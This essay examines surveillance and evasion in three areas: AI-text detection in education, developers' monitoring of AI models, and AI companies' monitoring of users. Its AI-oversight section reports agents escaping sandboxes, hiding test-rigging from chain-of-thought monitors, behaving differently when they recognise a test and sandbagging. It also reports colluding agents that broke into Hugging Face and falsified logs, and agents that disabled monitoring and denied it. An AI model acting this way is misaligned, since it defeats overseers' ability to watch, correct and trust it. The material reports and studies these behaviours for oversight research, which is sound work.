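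Other detectors were much worse. OpenAI's detector caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and the company withdrew it in July 2023. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers and found that the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them on average. Students could also evade detection by paraphrasing the text with another program.

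Detectors have since become more accurate. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago, found that the best commercial detector made very few mistakes on longer passages. But a student has no good way to contest a probability score, and a university has little other evidence. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and dismissed roughly a quarter of all referrals. It stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025, though many other universities still use a detector.

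Some teachers now ask for a record of how the student wrote the essay. Grammarly and Turnitin sell tools that log typing, pasting and successive drafts. Honest students can use the log to defend themselves against a false accusation, so the demand comes partly from detectors' false positives. A text detector examines only the finished essay, whereas the log covers the whole time a student is writing, so universities that replaced detectors with logs have made detection more intrusive. Students can still easily beat the log by copying out an AI's answer from another screen.

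### Changing the task

Other universities changed the work they mark. The University of Sydney divides assessment into supervised tasks, where staff can control the use of AI, and open tasks, where students may generally use it. The open tasks no longer have a rule against AI for a detector to enforce. Sales of blue books, the paper booklets for handwritten exams, rose by about 80% over two academic years at the University of California, Berkeley.

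An exam supervised in person is still surveillance, but it is less intrusive than logging every keystroke, because it lasts a few hours and an invigilator walking around the room makes no recording. Remote exams can be much more intrusive. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that Cleveland State University had carried out an unreasonable search when it made a student show his bedroom to a webcam before a test. ACCA, a large accountancy body based in Britain, decided to end most of its remote exams from March 2026, and with them a form of home surveillance, because cheats were getting ahead of its safeguards.

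Aviation has a similar example. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), Bruce Schneier, the security expert who coined "security theater", says the most important improvements since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they must fight back. A locked door makes a smuggled knife much less useful to a hijacker without requiring more bag searches. Passengers and crew also overpowered Reid.

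Redesign has its own drawbacks. A three-hour exam cannot test whether someone can research a question for a month, and it is harder on distance learners and some disabled students. Redesign also requires an operator who controls the task, as a university does when it decides what counts as an essay. A bank cannot change what makes money laundering profitable.

### What favours withdrawal

Five of the measures in the table were chosen because they were withdrawn, so they cannot by themselves show why others persist. For comparison, the table also includes three that have stayed: the American limit on liquids in hand luggage, cash reports by banks, and whereabouts filing by athletes.

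| Measure | Did many people notice the burden? | Was there public evidence of low yield? | Was a substitute ready? | Could people leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Yes, in advance | Yes | Yes, other encryption | Yes |
| Bulk phone records | Yes, after the leak | Yes | Yes, targeted requests | Hardly |
| Apple's photo scans | Yes, in advance | No, they never ran | Partly | Yes |
| Shoe removal | Yes | No | Disputed | Partly, through PreCheck |
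| AI-text detectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not students |
| Liquids limit (kept) | Yes | No | At some airports | No |
| Cash reports (kept) | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Athletes' whereabouts (kept) | No, only athletes | Disputed | No | Only by leaving sport |

The only condition that all five withdrawals share is a burden that many people notice. That isn't enough on its own. Heathrow dropped its 100-millilitre liquids limit in January 2026 only after installing scanners that produce a three-dimensional image of each bag, so passengers there accept a more detailed scan in return for less trouble. A noticeable burden isn't always necessary either, since WADA's ethics panel advised against tracking athletes' phones before the tracking had affected any athlete.

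Evidence that a measure yields little seems to matter less than one might hope. Such evidence helped end the phone programme, where a court and Congress were ready to act on it, but banks still file cash reports that agencies seldom look at. Evasion can produce this kind of evidence, as Blaze's forgery and the paraphrasing programs did. In those cases, evasion made the measure easier to abandon, contrary to the ratchet thesis.

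Companies face more pressure than governments when people can leave. Buyers could ignore the Clipper chip and Apple's customers could go elsewhere, but nobody can realistically opt out of the banking system. Where people cannot leave, withdrawing a measure generally requires a court, a legislature or a minister willing to take the blame, as when the Treasury exempted American companies from the ownership register.

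An expiry date reduces the need for such courage, because the measure ends unless its supporters can win a vote to keep it. The NSA's phone programme came up for renewal in 2015 and 2020. Expiry dates do not always work, as the 14 permanent provisions of the Patriot Act show. The public can also judge whether a measure deserves renewal only if it knows the measure exists. When Congress renewed section 215 in 2006 and 2011, most Americans did not know that the NSA was using it to collect their phone records.

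## Is oversight of AI models moving from their outputs to their internal workings?

The evaders in every case so far have been people, but AI developers also have to watch for rule-breaking by the models they build. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by writing code, running commands and using websites with little supervision. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will stay within its instructions. They typically have one capable model review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the British government's AI Security Institute.

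### From answers to activations

The shallowest form of oversight is checking the model's answers. A tester might ask how to make a poison and see whether the model refuses. This shows what the model will tell people, but not how it would behave if it had a company's passwords and several hours to work unsupervised.

Developers can also read the log of an agent's actions, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed. A log can reveal a harmful action whatever the agent's reason for it, but that reason is often unclear from the log alone. An agent that deletes a file, for example, may be tidying up or hiding evidence.

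AISI tested this layer by having agents try to escape from a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. The monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

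The next layer is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. It can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model monitor another that was learning to cheat on coding tasks by making the tests pass without doing the work. A monitor that saw only the actions caught 60% of the cheating, while one that read the chain of thought caught 95%.

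However, a model does not have to write down everything that affects its answer. When Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions the same year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only about a quarter of the cases where it used them. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

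The deepest layer consists of the activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. To build one, researchers record the activations while the model handles examples that they have labelled, perhaps as honest or deceptive, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. For new text, the probe calculates

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

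where the a's are activations and the w's are weights, and it raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The early spam filters added up weighted scores in much the same way, but for the words in a message.

Nix Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested deception probes on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in early 2025. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversation, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. False positives would still be a problem in everyday use. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, the developer would get about 100 false alarms for every deceptive response it caught.

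A probe's score also does not show what the model is planning. Other interpretability tools break the activations into patterns that often match recognisable concepts. Researchers can then add or suppress a pattern to see whether the model behaves differently, a technique called steering.

Developers can also monitor groups of agents as well as single agents. If many agents each do a small part of a forbidden job, each agent's log may look harmless on its own. A monitor then has to compare the logs and look for places where the agents could be leaving each other messages.

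### When developers began to look deeper

OpenAI began monitoring chains of thought as soon as it had a product that relied on them. Its September 2024 system card for o1-preview, the safety report published with the model, described an experimental monitor for deception. OpenAI built the monitor because it saw readable reasoning as a new opportunity. By August 2025 it was running a similar monitor on conversations representative of real use, and found signs of deception in 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses, down from 4.8% for an earlier model, o3.

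This step had little to do with evasion. Models reason in writing because it helps them solve harder problems, and developers could read the resulting text, much as the police could use location records that phone companies already kept.

Anthropic gave a more defensive reason for examining a model's internal workings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested, and Anthropic wanted to know whether its good behaviour depended on that. The model's system card, published in September 2025, was Anthropic's first to include tests based on interpretability.

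In 2025 developers could still rely partly on their models' limitations. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, set out tests of whether a model could work out facts about its own situation and find ways around oversight. A model that fails these tests very probably cannot succeed at scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while deceiving its developer), so there is less need to examine its activations. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) also relied on its model's weaknesses, including a limited ability to reason subtly about evaluation.

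These arguments become less convincing as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. The best earlier model solved problems that would take a strong contest student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, so it can do much more reasoning that does not appear in the chain of thought that monitors check.

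This may partly result from design choices. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason outside the usual sequence of written steps. If so, the developer weakened the monitor while trying to build a better model, and the model did not have to evade anything.

AISI also asked models to leave particular things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, without being told to.

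### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. When Anthropic ran automated audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model wrote in about 13% of the transcripts that it might be in a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested.

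Some models also reason about the detector itself. In an example from OpenAI, a model was told not to use code for its intermediate calculations. It considered whether anyone would know, realised that its tool use would be visible, and decided to obey. Awareness of the monitor deterred the model in this case, but the example also suggests that it might have disobeyed if it had expected nobody to look.

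A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared tests in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle with similar decisions in real use. All six OpenAI models they studied did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

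The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. A model might, for example, mistake a warning for an obstacle it was supposed to overcome. So evaluation awareness can mislead a developer even if the model is trying to do what the testers want.

In one experiment, an Anthropic model came closer to evasion. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in a situation designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and measured the effect in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

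Interpretability can also help when a model suspects a test but doesn't write that it does. Anthropic's researchers found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations associated with artificial or suspicious scenarios. When they suppressed some of these patterns, misbehaviour became more common in some tests. The model's good results had therefore depended partly on recognising the tests, and nobody could have established this by reading its answers.

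Such an experiment is hard to interpret because suppressing a pattern may also affect other things. Tim Hua and colleagues therefore tried the method on a model whose hidden behaviour they already knew. They had trained it to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a program handles) when it identified its situation as a test, but not in real use. Steering made it write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. This shows that the method can work, at least on a habit that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

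### Why punishing what a monitor sees can spoil it

A developer who finds cheating in a chain of thought will want to train it away. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

Suppose a model earns 10 points if its code passes the tests. Honest work passes 30% of the time, so it earns 3 points on average, while rigging the tests always earns 10. The developer then deducts 8 points whenever a monitor sees a plan to cheat in the chain of thought. Open cheating now earns 2 points, less than honest work. But cheating without mentioning it in the chain of thought still earns 10, so training will favour hidden cheating if the model ever tries it.

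Baker and colleagues found that when they penalized a model for thoughts about cheating, it cheated less at first. With more training, it learned to cheat without revealing its intentions. The monitor had worked very well when the researchers only used it to watch the model, but now it missed most of the cheating.

Google came across the same problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The model's use of words related to cheating fell by 61%, but features of its solutions associated with cheating rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts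 that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have thought that most of the problem had gone, when it had become worse. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run.

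Training can make a model's written reasoning misleading even without such a penalty, and even when the developer doesn't mean to train the reasoning at all. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which open models were trained on tasks they could cheat on. Some runs included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from how it wrote before training. The models in these runs learned to cheat while their chains of thought described solving the problem properly, presumably because that kind of reasoning was closer to what they had written before.

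### Keeping detectors out of training

In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and about 40 other researchers, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, called the chain of thought a new but fragile opportunity for safety. They argued that models need to write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough, and that developers could lose this opportunity through further training or new designs. They asked developers to measure how well each model's chain of thought can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

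Google says it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. This restraint limits how developers use the data but not how much they collect. Game companies similarly delay bans so that cheat developers learn less about what the software has detected.

The same reasoning applies to probes and other tests. A developer can use some detectors to train a model and reserve others for testing. If the model passes the reserved tests, it is less likely to have merely learned to satisfy the detectors used in training.

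Even a detector kept out of training becomes less reliable with repeated use, though. Suppose that a probe has a 90% chance of catching a deceptive model, and a developer retrains the model and tries again every time the probe raises an alarm. If every version is deceptive and the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten will pass. The developer would then have selected a deceptive model that the probe misses, without ever training on the probe's score.

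Restraint is also hard to maintain in a complicated training system. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had let graders see the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview. Developers can also be slow to notice how much control a model has over its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its chain of thought, but that nobody knew this at release because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist.

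### What happened when 1,200 agents found each other

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR sent two of its staff and a contractor to examine the records, and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to use a particular security flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data. In about 30% to 40% of the exercises, this was unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face,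 mainly to learn how the exercises were scored.

The log of actions was unreliable. Agents developed a way to make it show one command when they had run another, and METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications were small tests, and the agents' preparations for them remained visible, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones.

The agents made no such effort to disguise their chains of thought. They wrote openly about faking evidence, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical before joining it. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR tentatively suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about graders reading their reasoning because OpenAI avoids training on it. They might also have got the idea from a paper about the exercises. If the first explanation is right, OpenAI preserved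 the best evidence of what the agents were doing by not training on their reasoning.

The agents were also evading a check that OpenAI had not installed. They had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden data for any exercise, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. A model that merely expects closer monitoring may therefore start preparing to evade it, which makes it harder to tell whether evasion or monitoring came first.

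METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so it's unclear whether a monitor missed the warning signs or no monitor was looking for them. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The isolation had failed, and evidence of the plan was in text that OpenAI was already storing. Paying more attention to that text and to the connections between agents would probably have helped more than examining any one agent more deeply.

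Reading it all would have been difficult, however, because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. In six days they used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR could not rule out that it had lied. The investigators had no access to the model behind the other 95%, so they could not examine its activations.

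OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential material, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. OpenAI published its own account the same day as METR, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still had not disclosed some matters.

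After the break-in, OpenAI shut down the main model involved, restricted access to it and announced plans to expand chain-of-thought monitoring. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests until it had restricted the agents' internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design, as described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes made monitoring broader and faster but did not extend it further into the models' internal workings, and some, such as restricting internet access, were not monitoring. Removing the impossible exercises would also remove much of the reason to cheat.

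More monitoring helps only if the agent cannot turn it off. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents disabled safety monitoring during routine coding tasks, and that one of them denied it. Nobody yet knows why they did it. Game companies faced a similar weakness when their anti-cheat software ran on a computer the cheat controlled. An AI developer has an easier remedy because it can run the monitor on a machine the agent cannot reach.

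### What interpretability cannot yet do

Some researchers who develop interpretability tools doubt that developers should depend on them. In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that such tools would not reliably find a deceptive AI. They capture only part of what happens in a model, and failing to find deception does not prove there is none. Nanda's team had recently found that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking activations into concepts, did worse than simple probes at recognising harmful requests. Nanda still thought interpretability tools were worth using alongside other methods.

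Probes for deception are hard to test, as Nanda explained with Lewis Smith and Bilal Chughtai later that year. Researchers need examples that they know to be deceptive, and a false statement isn't enough, because the model may be mistaken or playing a role. Researchers can instruct a model to lie, but a probe that detects lying on request may miss a model that lies for its own purposes.

AISI ran a contest that avoided some of this uncertainty. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly in tests, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably, even with access to the models' activations. Retraining the models on a correct example did bring out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved the models that had not been underperforming deliberately.

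Activations can also be disguised. Luke Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker with access to a model's internals could reduce a probe's detection rate for harmful behaviour from 100% to zero while getting the model to misbehave 90% of the time. Ordinary users do not have that access, and a model cannot adjust its own activations so precisely just by deciding to. But training can adjust them, so a developer who penalised whatever a probe detected might make the probe unreliable, as Baker and colleagues did with their monitor.

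Interpretability has had some successes. In March 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found it, using interpretability along with other methods. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so interpretability alone does not explain the difference.

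### Evasion or better tools?

Evaluation awareness gave Anthropic a good reason to examine activations in 2025. The company could do so because its researchers had worked on interpretability for years, and in 2024 had extracted millions of concepts from one of its commercial models. Evasion and better tools therefore both contributed, and it is hard to say how soon Anthropic would have used the tools if its models had never recognised a test.

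Saving computation is a clearer motive for some uses of probes. The model computes its activations anyway, so reading them takes little extra work. Anthropic's original filter for dangerous requests added about 24% to the computation needed to run a model, while a version that used probes for the first check added about 1%.

Other responses to evaluation awareness do not require examining a model's internal workings. OpenAI has begun to track how its models' behaviour differs between tests and real use. It also monitors models in training and inside the company, and uses other agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). This broader monitoring may itself mean reading more of what users write.

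Developers also differ from the testers and police in the earlier cases because they already have access to everything their models compute. Once they are reading the activations, they have no deeper layer to demand. They lack a reliable way to interpret the activations, so oversight could improve a great deal without collecting anything new.

Developers could also keep the shallower layers useful by building models that are easier to monitor. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that advances in capability should not make AI harder to scrutinise. A developer who followed this principle would reject a technique that moved reasoning out of the written text, even if it made the model better. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

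## Does misuse of AI lead companies and governments to watch people more closely?

A developer that monitors its AI models also reads much of what people type to them, since a model's answer makes little sense without the request. Some users want help with fraud, hacking or weapons, and the companies look for them. The table lists the main changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, with dates taken from the companies' own policies and announcements.

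| Date | Change | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI starts asking organisations for a government ID before they can use some advanced models | Misuse by some developers |
| August 2025 | OpenAI discloses that it may tell the police about threats to other people | Reports of users in crisis, and a lawsuit |
| October 2025 | Anthropic starts keeping chats for five years if users let it train on them | Product development |
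| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating the ages of ChatGPT users | Lawsuits over harm to teenagers |
| February 2026 | Anthropic tightens checks on educational, research and start-up accounts | Evasion through fake accounts |
| February 2026 | OpenAI promises to search harder for banned users who return | A mass shooting, and evasion |
| June 2026 | Anthropic requires 30 days' storage of all traffic to its strongest models | A more capable model, and evasion |
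| July 2026 | Anthropic's privacy policy adds identity and age checks | Abuse and legal duties in general |
| August 2026 | Both companies plan to let business customers hold the monitoring data | Customers' objections |

Evasion played a clear part in three of the eight steps towards more monitoring. The last row is a step in the other direction.

### What the companies keep

OpenAI and Anthropic both run classifiers over conversations as they happen. By default, OpenAI also keeps logs of developers' prompts and its models' answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its systems flag it, even when the customer has a zero data retention contract, under which the company normally stores nothing (Anthropic, *API and data retention*).

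American law requires companies to report child abuse material they find, but not to search for it. Anthropic searches voluntarily, and in the first half of 2026 it made 12,614 reports after matching uploads with known material, 2,018 after software judged new material to be abusive, and 193 about grooming and similar offences. About 85% of the reports came from matching, which relies least on software's judgement.

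Under Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the longest storage period, five years, applies to users who let the company train on their chats, so it has little to do with misuse.

### Why one message at a time is not enough

The June 2026 rule applied to businesses that had negotiated zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing attacks that can be seen only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work.

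If a filter blocks 99% of such variations and each try is independent, a person who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. A company that stores the messages can see that the filter has refused one customer about 297 times, whereas the requests would look unrelated if it discarded them.

Attackers can also split a job into harmless-looking parts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations by giving it small tasks and pretending to be a security firm. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some attackers use passwords stolen from businesses, which is hard to notice without a record of normal use. These tactics are a strong argument for keeping some record of earlier requests, but they don't settle who should keep it or whether 30 days is the right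 length.

Customers objected quickly. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

On 19 August OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep offering zero data retention. It previewed a system in which software looks for patterns in data that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert. Anthropic then announced a similar system, built with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Flags will go to the customer's own reviewers,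 and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the default retention period for its strongest models was still 30 days in late November, though eligible businesses could temporarily have zero retention until the new system was ready. AWS, which resells the models, said that arrangement would end on 31 December 2026. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers and, in serious cases, to have people review what its classifiers flag.

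The main criticism of both designs, made in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is that software written by the AI company still has to unlock and read the data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit or its exact criteria for "unsafe" use. The new systems are as intrusive as the old ones in how deeply and how long they examine messages, but fewer outsiders can see those messages, which matters a great deal to a bank or a law firm.

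This reversal came within three months, while attackers were still active. The customers who won it could take their business elsewhere. Consumers could leave too, but no single consumer is big enough to negotiate. Zero retention does not cover the Free, Pro or Max versions of Claude.

### What can happen to stored conversations

A company that stores conversations may later be forced to keep them. In May 2025, a court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI said zero-retention customers were unaffected because it did not keep their data.

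Stored chats can also change owners. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. People talk to such chatbots about their relationships and mental health. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats. A buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says user data will move with the service, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

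Adult users' chats will therefore probably pass to an owner those users did not choose. If Character.AI had deleted chats after 30 days, far fewer chats would have been in dispute, although people who want a companion that remembers them might not have used it. Nobody collected these chats to catch people evading detection, but any archive built for safety would face the same risk if its owner failed.

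### Studying use without reading chats

Anthropic built a less intrusive tool, Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024. It studies how people use Claude in aggregate:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers and groups those that are similar.
3. A model gives each group a title and description, again without private details. Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations.
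4. Clio arranges the groups into broader topics, and another model checks the results for anything that could identify a person.

Analysts see the groups rather than the conversations. To test accuracy, the researchers made up 19,476 conversations on known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. To test privacy, they had a model look for private details in the output of successive stages, and it found very few in the final output. The privacy test would miss any detail that this model overlooked.

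Clio has caught misuse that checks on single conversations missed. It found a network of accounts using similar prompts to write search engine spam, although no conversation broke the rules by itself. It also showed where ordinary classifiers had flagged harmless content, such as combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

Clio's minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides a lone attacker. So when Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it lets a few authorised staff link results back to accounts. Anthropic can then use Clio to choose whom to watch, but a model still reads everyone's messages first.

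### When to call the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for content about violence. Human reviewers looked at it, and OpenAI banned the user but did not tell the police. Eight months later, according to Canadian police, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)).

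OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm that has sued OpenAI, says about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police. It also quotes OpenAI's worry that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

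OpenAI's policy chief, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government that the company had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to police some months earlier. She said that a user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds that trigger an automated flag. The Logic reported that ministers had threatened legislation if OpenAI did not change. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) explains that American and Canadian law allow but do not require a company to tell the authorities about an emergency.

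More data might not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025, because its staff had read the messages and disagreed about what they meant. The attacker later evaded detection by opening a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name. OpenAI responded by promising to detect returning users better, which requires recognising the same person behind a new account.

### Proving who you are

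Banned users can open new accounts, so AI companies, like banks before them, have begun to check users' identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic may ask for these when someone wants certain capabilities or during what it calls routine integrity checks. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal.

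The reason for the timing is unclear. Techzine suggested that the checks might help Anthropic restore access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the US government had blocked for foreign users days after their release. An Anthropic engineer said the policy was unrelated to those models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The same article mentions a security incident that left about 2,500 files of Persona data accessible on a government-authorised system, though nobody has fully explained how sensitive the files were. Critics worry that a few vendors will end up holding facial images and documents from millions of people. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has raised a similar concern about federal identity checks.

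OpenAI's software estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from behavioural signals, such as the hours when the account is active. An adult whom it misjudges can send a selfie to Persona to prove their age. A false positive leads to a more intrusive test, even though most of these adults were not evading anything.

Companies also restrict their most dangerous capabilities to people they have vetted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, while anyone can use Fable 5.1. The first Fable and Mythos models were the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable. OpenAI introduced identity checks for security work in February 2026. Vetting is intrusive for a few people, but it lets a company refuse dangerous requests from everyone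 else without identifying them.

### Fake accounts and copied models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

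That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day for a month, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A limit on each account would therefore catch little of the copying unless it also stopped ordinary customers. Anthropic had to connect the accounts through shared payment methods, internet addresses and synchronised timing. It says it traced some of them to particular researchers. But resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

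On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency published an advisory that accused six Chinese companies of AI distillation campaigns. *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* (Edwards, 2026) lists the three immediate actions the agencies recommended to AI companies: looking for anomalous accounts, subtly altering the answers they give to suspected copiers, and sharing intelligence with each other and with cloud providers.

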